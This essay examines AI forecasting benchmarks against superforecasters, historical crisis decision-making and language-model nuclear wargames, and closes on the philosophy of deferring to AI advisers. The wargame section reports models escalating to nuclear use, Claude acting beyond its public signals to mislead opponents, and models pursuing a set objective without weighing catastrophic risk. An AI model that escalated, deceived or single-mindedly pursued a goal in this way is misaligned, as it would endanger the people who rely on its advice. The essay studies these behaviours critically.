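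A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Two well-calibrated forecasters can still differ in skill. Suppose 60 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

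Tetlock became interested in scoring experts partly because highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). After his study of political experts, he helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. The project called the most accurate 2% each year superforecasters.

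Superforecasters are mostly generalists, but they seem to forecast about as well as specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with experts on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### ForecastBench

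The same institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new questions of two kinds. Templates automatically turn public records into dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% above the month's figure. These questions cover periods from a week to ten years. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from websites that combine many people's forecasts. Their topics include elections, wars and other events that may have no convenient data series.

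In July 2024, members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions drawn from both types. The superforecasters' median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best model's. The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did only about as well as the median member of the public.

Later systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the superforecasters' adjusted score. On the 57 market questions with known answers, they averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, which means they did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from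 forecasters' results.

Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so the adjustment would be unfair if the superforecasters had happened to get more of those questions. But correcting for the mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters still led the best systems by 0.017 Brier points overall in January 2026. They expected the systems to catch up in November 2026 if progress continued at the same rate, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

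The systems caught up sooner than that central estimate. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above them on market questions. On an early leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

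"Statistically indistinguishable" means luck could easily explain the gap between a system and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure is about 15%. This doesn't prove the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, and the institute describes the result as closer to parity than to AI superiority.

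### How the leading system makes a forecast

Suppose someone asks Cassi's system whether a neighbouring country will call up its reservists by Friday. The system first writes smaller questions, such as whether the army has cancelled leave, and turns them into web searches. It collects recent documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models each make a forecast, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

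The January version had an extra step for market questions. If its forecast differed greatly from the market price, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

xAI's method was simpler. It gave its Grok model web search and a programming tool, had it make eight forecasts, and took the average. Like the chess models that outplayed the people they had copied, both systems benefit from combining judgments that go wrong in different ways. Both are also equipped models, so their scores don't show how well a model could forecast from its training text alone.

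### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, replied within days in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The company has a financial interest in the result because it sells human forecasts to governments and businesses, but these facts about the human panel are not in dispute.

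A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This complaint is fair for a single model but less so for Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. It had apparently published no results from that round by early December. The new panel will be harder to treat as a purely human standard if its members can use AI. de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

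Another objection is that ForecastBench tests so many systems that one could pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected this to happen eventually. If 100 systems each had a 2% chance of passing the mark by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. Luck is a less likely explanation when systems from three companies reach about the same level within a few months, but it could well determine which of them comes first.

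Critics also think the questions favour machines that can look up a lot of data quickly. The institute accepts this for dataset questions, which is why it emphasised Cassi's result on market questions. But Good Judgment points out that some market questions also favour such machines, for example whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Temperature records would help a lot in forecasting this, even though no database could contain the answer in advance. A prime minister trying to judge whether a neighbouring country is about to attack has much less data to look up.

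### Leaning on the market price

The most serious objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due for each market question, and a model can do fairly well by repeating it. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The superforecasters saw these prices too, and some used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% was about right. So the prices didn't give the machines an unfair advantage, but they make both groups' scores a poor guide to how well each would forecast without a market.

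In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes the market price as the one the forecasters "were handed", but the calculation used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one they had seen. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than someone who copied the older price.

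Dominus also gives scores for market questions on an index where 100 is perfect and higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system, with the price | 76.6 |

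Without the market price, the test models did barely better than someone who always said 50%. They lacked the research tools that Cassi's system has, and many were old, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably do much better. But nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi's system, and the prime minister will have no well-informed market to consult about a secret military crisis.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each looks significantly better than the market if tested alone, and Dominus considers such a test fair because others had singled them out in advance. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had topped the leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

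According to Good Judgment's summary of a Financial Times comparison, an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but a market forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters, so this one decision is very weak evidence that they forecast better. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence.

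### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters, without letting the bots see the human forecasts. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts on the 99 questions.

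On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the Pros gave. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 70% and the event happened, the bots score about −15. An average of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, clearly losing to the Pros. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank further in the summer, to −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. These results weaken an argument in Good Judgment's July reply, which cited the Pros' large lead in earlier Metaculus tournaments.

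The best individual people were still ahead of the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining all 274 summer bots into one team didn't close the gap either. The team scored −12.08, presumably because weak bots outnumbered strong ones.

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their reasoning that much of the remaining error is chance and people are already near the limit. The results so far fit this prediction, since the systems are now roughly as accurate as trained people but not clearly better. They also fit steady improvement that has only just reached the human level, so the next year or two should be more informative.

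### Analysis in place of experience

Either way, the results cast some doubt on premise (1), that strategic judgment requires tacit or lived knowledge. de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still thinks language models lack the sense people get from experience of how things tend to go. But he now thinks this matters less than he once did. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans.

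This supports Csaszar's point that a machine may choose well by a different method, at least when predicting public events, which is one part of strategy. De Neufville's work for Preseen gives him a reason to be optimistic, but in 2025 he argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and changed his mind after their results improved. However, the method needs information to analyse, and reading faster will not reveal what the neighbour's officers say about an attack if they discuss it only in a closed room.

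### What a good forecaster may still lack

Someone has to decide what to forecast, and in a tournament the organisers do this by writing precise questions and leaving out those that nobody can settle. The prime minister might ask her adviser whether the neighbour will attack this week, when a better question would be whether a solar storm has damaged the satellites. A perfect answer to the first question wouldn't lead her to the second, and ForecastBench doesn't measure the ability to think of it.

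Even the right question may not help her choose. Suppose again that the risk of war is 4% if she waits and 7% if she puts troops on alert. If her adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that she will wait, it should forecast

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 7% = 4.6%

This forecast could be perfectly calibrated and still not show her which option is safer. She needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of war if she takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters.

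A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading. In the 200 incident files, governments mostly waited when their opponents were calm, so anyone forecasting from the files would be right to expect less fighting after a government waited. Waiting was still the more dangerous choice. To test whether AI can distinguish what usually follows a decision from what the decision causes, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, which nobody can do with a real crisis.

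Conditional forecasts also cover only the options that somebody has already thought of, so they can't replace the work of inventing new ones.

Tournaments also favour habits that may be dangerous in a crisis. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, and half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The advice works less well when change is fast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Alexander gives this as an example of how these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

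Mistakes about rare disasters can have little effect on the Brier score. If the true risk of war is 5%, an adviser that estimates 1% adds only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to its average score, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over the market. Yet the difference between 1% and 5% might determine whether a prime minister telephones the neighbour's president that night.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If the adviser puts the risk of war at 80% and the prime minister prevents the war by acting on the warning, the forecast scores 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored at 50%. If a 90% forecast frightens her into a mobilisation that starts the war, it scores 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

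Small effects of this kind can matter too. Suppose she moves more troops to the border the higher her adviser's forecast is, and the neighbour reacts to the troops. If the forecast is f, let the true risk be

0.05 + 0.5f

A forecast of 5% then produces a risk of 7.5%. The only forecast that matches the risk it produces is 10%, so a perfectly calibrated adviser would say 10%. She can't learn from that forecast that the risk would have been 5% if she had left the troops where they were.

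## Novel crises and what simulations of them show

Nothing quite like the prime minister's crisis has happened before, but most of its parts are familiar. Satellites have failed before, and governments have often blamed one another on weak evidence. How much she or her adviser can learn from the past depends on what is new.

### Degrees of novelty

Sometimes only the details of a crisis are new. If a patrol strays across the border at a river where none has before, a general can reasonably expect the neighbour's officers to respond as they did when patrols strayed elsewhere.

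A new combination of known parts is harder to judge because the parts may affect one another. An accusation is often bluster, but it may be more serious if it comes from officers who have lost the satellites that warn them of an attack. New combinations are common. If a crisis can have or lack each of ten features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, about twice the number of international crises since 1918 in the main scholarly database. An adviser therefore needs a theory of how the parts interact as well as a list of past cases.

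In a new kind of situation, the theory may fail too. In August 1945, nobody had seen how rival states behave when a single bomb can destroy a city. Within a year, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now have to be averting wars rather than winning them. He reasoned from what the bomb could do and what governments want. This general knowledge was enough for an important conclusion about strategy, but he still faced Knightian uncertainty because he could not put odds on a particular war.

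People in a crisis may not know how novel it is. The most dangerous mistake is probably treating a new kind of situation as an old one with new details.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Many parts of the problem had precedents. The Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and given up the next year without a war. The United States had put nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. But no government had tried to make another nuclear power remove its missiles from an ally's territory.

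Precedent had already misled Kennedy's government. In September, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, because it had no known record of doing anything similar. John McCone, the head of the CIA, disagreed. Soviet troops were installing advanced anti-aircraft missiles on the island, and he thought these must be there to protect something valuable. He was right, and his argument was easy to put into words.

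The options changed as the advisers talked. By the end of the first meeting, Kennedy was sure that the United States would have to bomb the missile sites. That evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a blockade to stop more weapons from arriving. Over the next few days, some advisers objected that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor, and the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. A blockade would also leave Kennedy free to attack later. He announced one on 22 October. His brother Robert, who took part in the meetings, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within a day, it would have chosen something much riskier.

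None of them knew how dangerous an attack would have been. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the US estimate, with almost a hundred short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. The US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make Soviet submarines surface, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

Someone who had read everything published by 1962 could have worked out that a blockade was easier to reverse than bombing, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resented the missiles in Turkey. That reader would probably have made the same mistake the intelligence agencies made in September, and could not have known about the short-range weapons. Kennedy's most experienced advisers did not know about them either, because this information was secret rather than tacit knowledge gained from experience.

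Personal experience may have mattered on 27 October, when Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, thought Khrushchev would withdraw them if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them the next day and made roughly that claim. But Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove US missiles from Turkey, so Thompson's idea might not have been enough on its own.

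The crisis ended without a nuclear exchange, and no two states have ever fought one. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, but Japan had none. Generals can therefore learn about such a war only from books, exercises and simulations, and the same is true of language models.

### The first wargames with language models

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated countries, while another model described the consequences. All five escalated, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study found much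 the same in 12 later models.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the design with one small model and reduced its escalation by changing its temperature and the wording of its instructions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison. National-security experts and players simulated by language models separately played the same two-move game about a clash between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Because both groups faced the same scenario, its rules alone can't explain the difference between them. However, the models are now long out of date, and the game had no nuclear options.

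### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026). In its simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

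On every turn, a model assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could see what the other had signalled and done in recent turns.

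The game also included accidents. Any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The first figure may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne counted every action ranked above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those were threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing something less extreme. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the study's chart counts these accidents as the model's own behaviour. The objection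 is fair, though the study's text explains the accidents.

The models usually did not back down after an opponent's nuclear threat or strike. They de-escalated after about 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signalling alone. For actions at or above tactical nuclear use, the paper reports a de-escalation rate of 18% in one place and 14% in another.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. But in 45 choices, about 7% of the total, a model picked "Return to Start Line", which meant sending all its forces back to where they had been before the crisis. Most diplomats would call that de-escalation, but the models never gave up anything they had held at the start.

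### How deadlines reversed the winners

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
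| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in games without a deadline, even while it was losing, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. On the last turn of one game, it was behind and reasoned that the risk of nuclear use was extreme but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which described a threat to the state's survival, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

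Its opponents failed to predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into an attack on Gemini's cities. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a milder move. A strategist who relies on an opponent's record can make the same mistake when that opponent's situation changes.

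Claude misled its opponents in a different way. In minor confrontations its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at higher levels of escalation 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled. The models could deceive one another but were not very good at noticing a pattern of deception. Claude's opponents had access to its recent signals and actions and still failed to adapt.

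### Later tests

Newer models have since replaced all three, and nobody seems to have repeated Payne's games with the leading models of late 2026. Studies with other designs suggest that his results depended heavily on the set-up.

League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) came closest to a replication. Its AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals, and they tested nuclear weapons as a warning but avoided war. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players did not even conduct tests. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

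League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they had players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they can't tell whether the free-form moves or the missing goals explain why their first two versions stayed calmer than Payne's games.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test using single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 crises that could turn nuclear. They varied which country was deciding and how the question described the danger, and asked every version five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

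The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure is for whole games. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

and a 9% chance per decision would be enough to reach 95%. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But a small chance of disaster in each answer can become a large one when a leader consults an adviser many times.

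The answers also varied between runs. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If the prime minister asks her adviser once, she may not learn what it would usually recommend. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so we can't tell from their study whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

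*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with humans, though the humans were students. Groups of students had played crisis simulations on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland, and six models then chose from the same lists of actions. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation in these exercises wasn't unique to the models. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became harsher.

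### Slants in what strategists write

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with human wargames, are not surprised that models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they attribute the escalation to what people have written about nuclear strategy. The classic works are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the other side believes it. Officials are more candid about the limits of such threats in private conversations that aren't published.

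To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir said he had told the Soviet ambassador that those missiles would soon be gone, but denied that this was part of a bargain. Theodore Sorensen, a former Kennedy aide who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had hidden how explicit the deal was. A student or machine that learned about the crisis from accounts published in the first few years after it would have underestimated how much Kennedy gave up.

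But Kennedy had secretly recorded his meetings. The recordings are now public and show him arguing that a trade would look reasonable to most people. A model trained today can learn from the transcripts.

Slants like this are easier to fix than gaps left by tacit knowledge, because people can publish what they once hid or ignored. Governments can release more documents, and Panda and Reddie urge their colleagues to write more about de-escalation. The prime minister could give her adviser the private minutes of her own government's past crises. She can't do much to get the neighbour's minutes, which the general hasn't read either.

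Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible rather than proven, and some indirect evidence supports it. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario, the nuclear power was already certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but in none of the 30 runs when it was in Japanese.

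The language of the model's reasoning seemed to matter most. With the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it also wrote more often about moral costs and lost lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that this reflects the memory of the atomic bombings in Japanese texts, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so the texts can't be the whole explanation.

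League and Dawson's results also count against the idea that the slant of the training text is enough to make models escalate. If it were, their players should have escalated before Red received its objective.

### What a game can say about an adviser

Panda and Reddie also object to calling these experiments wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study how people think under pressure, and a game between machines shows only how machines behave in games. They are right that we can learn little from Payne's results about how Kennedy's successors would act, but this matters less to the prime minister, who wants to know about the machine.

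For her, the question is whether a model that plays a leader in a game behaves the same way when it advises a real one. It may not, because a player can treat nuclear war as a move in a game, as human players sometimes do. League and Dawson note that wargames in general give players an unrealistic push towards action. An adviser with real intelligence reports and no score to maximise might be more careful. It might also be less careful if a frightened government pressed it for a decisive plan, but nobody has tested that.

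The games also resemble crises described in the models' training data. Payne's two leaders are recognisably Kennedy and Khrushchev, and he wanted models to draw on what they had learned about the Cold War. His scenarios test how models handle new details and new combinations of familiar parts, but provide very little evidence of how they would handle a new kind of situation.

### Poor judgment, obedience or good play?

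In Payne's games, escalation was often a good way to win. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and gaining enough territory ended the game. The models did not see the formula, but they could see how the territory changed. The scenarios also punished restraint. In one, the models were told that backing down would cost them their allies, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

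The deadline made this worse. Suppose a player is about to lose, and count winning as 1, losing as 0 and all-out nuclear war as −L. If escalating has a chance q of winning and a chance r of causing all-out war, it is better than accepting defeat only when

q > r × L

In the game, a player who caused a nuclear war was no worse off than one who lost on territory, so L was zero and any chance of winning justified the risk. A move that made sense in the game could be a terrible decision for a real country, where L might be 1,000. Then even a one-in-a-thousand risk of all-out war would outweigh a 75% chance of winning.

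The rules of Payne's game also made a real settlement hard to reach. Whatever one side gained the other lost, so no trade could leave both better off. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each gave up something the other valued more, and both avoided a war.

The rules did not force the models to escalate, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and hardly any territory changed hands. The scoring counts this as a narrow win for one side, but most governments would be very happy with the outcome. The other models chose differently under the same rules. Payne reports in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that they showed little horror at the idea of all-out war, even though he had reminded them of its effects. That looks like poor judgment if they thought they were deciding for real people and like ordinary play if they did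 not, but the study can't determine which was the case.

Restraint doesn't always show good judgment either. In a 2024 exercise by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, a team of Americans played China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one run by people and one by AI. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the China team backed down against the people, who seemed ready to fight, but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when facing the AI, which had signalled a preference for avoiding a confrontation. This was a single exercise, and real Chinese leaders might have read the signals differently.

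Obedience to a goal best explains League and Dawson's result, and it should worry the prime minister more than a preference for nuclear weapons would. She will have to give her adviser some objective. If she asks how to end the dispute on her terms, it may give her the best plan for that without addressing whether the dispute is worth the risk. A good chief of staff would raise that question first. She can check whether her adviser does by asking again with a different objective, such as avoiding a war on any acceptable terms, and comparing the two plans.

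## When an adviser deserves deference

By asking her adviser the same question with two different objectives, the prime minister can get two plans. She still has to decide how much either should count against her own view and the general's. She could use the advice in four ways:

- As a source of options. The adviser suggests moves, such as a joint investigation of the satellite failure, and she judges each one herself.
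- As evidence to weigh. If the adviser thinks the neighbour is bluffing, she moves some way towards that view.
- As a default. She follows the recommendation unless she finds a specific reason not to.
- As a replacement. She adopts the adviser's verdict and sets her own reasons aside.

A decision-maker who takes only options from an adviser isn't deferring to it. Bad ideas only take time to reject, although a list that leaves out the best move can still mislead her. She defers more if she weighs the advice, more still if she follows it by default, and most if she lets it replace her own view. Each step requires more evidence that the adviser is reliable. She can also defer to different degrees on different parts of a problem, for example by accepting the adviser's calculation of a neighbour's fuel supply but only weighing its forecast of what the neighbour will do.

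### The case for replacing one's own view

The best-known argument for replacement began as a theory of law. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that a legitimate authority provides a service. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that, for Raz, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. The directive then replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, which Raz calls pre-emption.

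One of Raz's examples is an arbitrator. Two companies in a dispute give the arbitrator the contract and their arguments, and the arbitrator rules. If one of them then weighs the ruling against the contract, it counts the contract twice and loses the benefit of having an arbitrator. Raz thought the same about letting expert advice pre-empt one's own assessment of the evidence: "If I do not do that, I do not ..."

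The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this argument to belief in 2012. If the prime minister conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a belief that survives her own reflection by believing what an expert believes, the expert's belief should replace her other reasons. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so she does not require an authority to have a mind.

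Supporters of deference often appeal to track records. Suppose an adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, the prime minister is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right and she is wrong on 32% of questions, while she is right and the adviser is wrong on 12%. So when they disagree, the adviser is right about 73% of the time. If she always follows the adviser, she is right 80% of the time. If she keeps her own view in a third of their disagreements, and picks those cases no better than chance, she is right only 73% of the time overall.

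### Why many philosophers would only weigh the advice

Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word seems to leave people helpless when the authority goes badly wrong. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, discusses Zagzebski's example of a reliable doctor who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should obviously stop trusting the doctor, but it is hard to see how they could if the doctor's word has replaced all their own reasons. Thomas Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, replies that a layperson can still check whether other experts disagree, whether the advice contradicts itself, and whether it conflicts with facts from other fields. These checks would catch a recommendation to evacuate the capital in an hour, but probably not a bad recommendation to wait twelve hours.

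McMyler raises a more basic problem with deference. A soldier can have a good reason to ignore his doubts and obey an order, but it is less clear that anyone can have a reason to ignore evidence when forming a belief. Evidence that a neighbouring country is mobilising still counts, whatever an expert thinks.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that replacement is even riskier with AI. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. They may also struggle to notice its errors because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. The second point fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can write about its doubts. But GLM-5 accurately reported its betting mistakes and still repeated them, so written doubts are not a dependable warning.

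Lange would treat the AI's output as one reason among others, and gives four conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

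Otherwise, the user should defer. Lange presents this rule as a way of weighing all the evidence, but in practice it makes following the advice the default.

In the prime minister's crisis, the first condition certainly holds and the fourth probably does, so under Lange's rule she should not defer. But nobody has validated the general in such a crisis either. If she applies the rule to everyone, she can defer to no one. She still has to act, so she needs to know how much to trust each adviser relative to the other.

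### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can have this kind of authority. Rico Hauswald argues that they can in a functional sense. As *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises his view, a user's relation to an AI system resembles a layperson's relation to a human expert, with a similar gap in knowledge and similar opacity. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reply that high predictive accuracy doesn't make a system a genuine expert. They rely on virtue epistemology, which defines knowledge and expertise by a thinker's intellectual abilities and character. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes a similar view, and warns that visible reasoning can lead people to defer to systems that lack expertise, judgment or responsibility.

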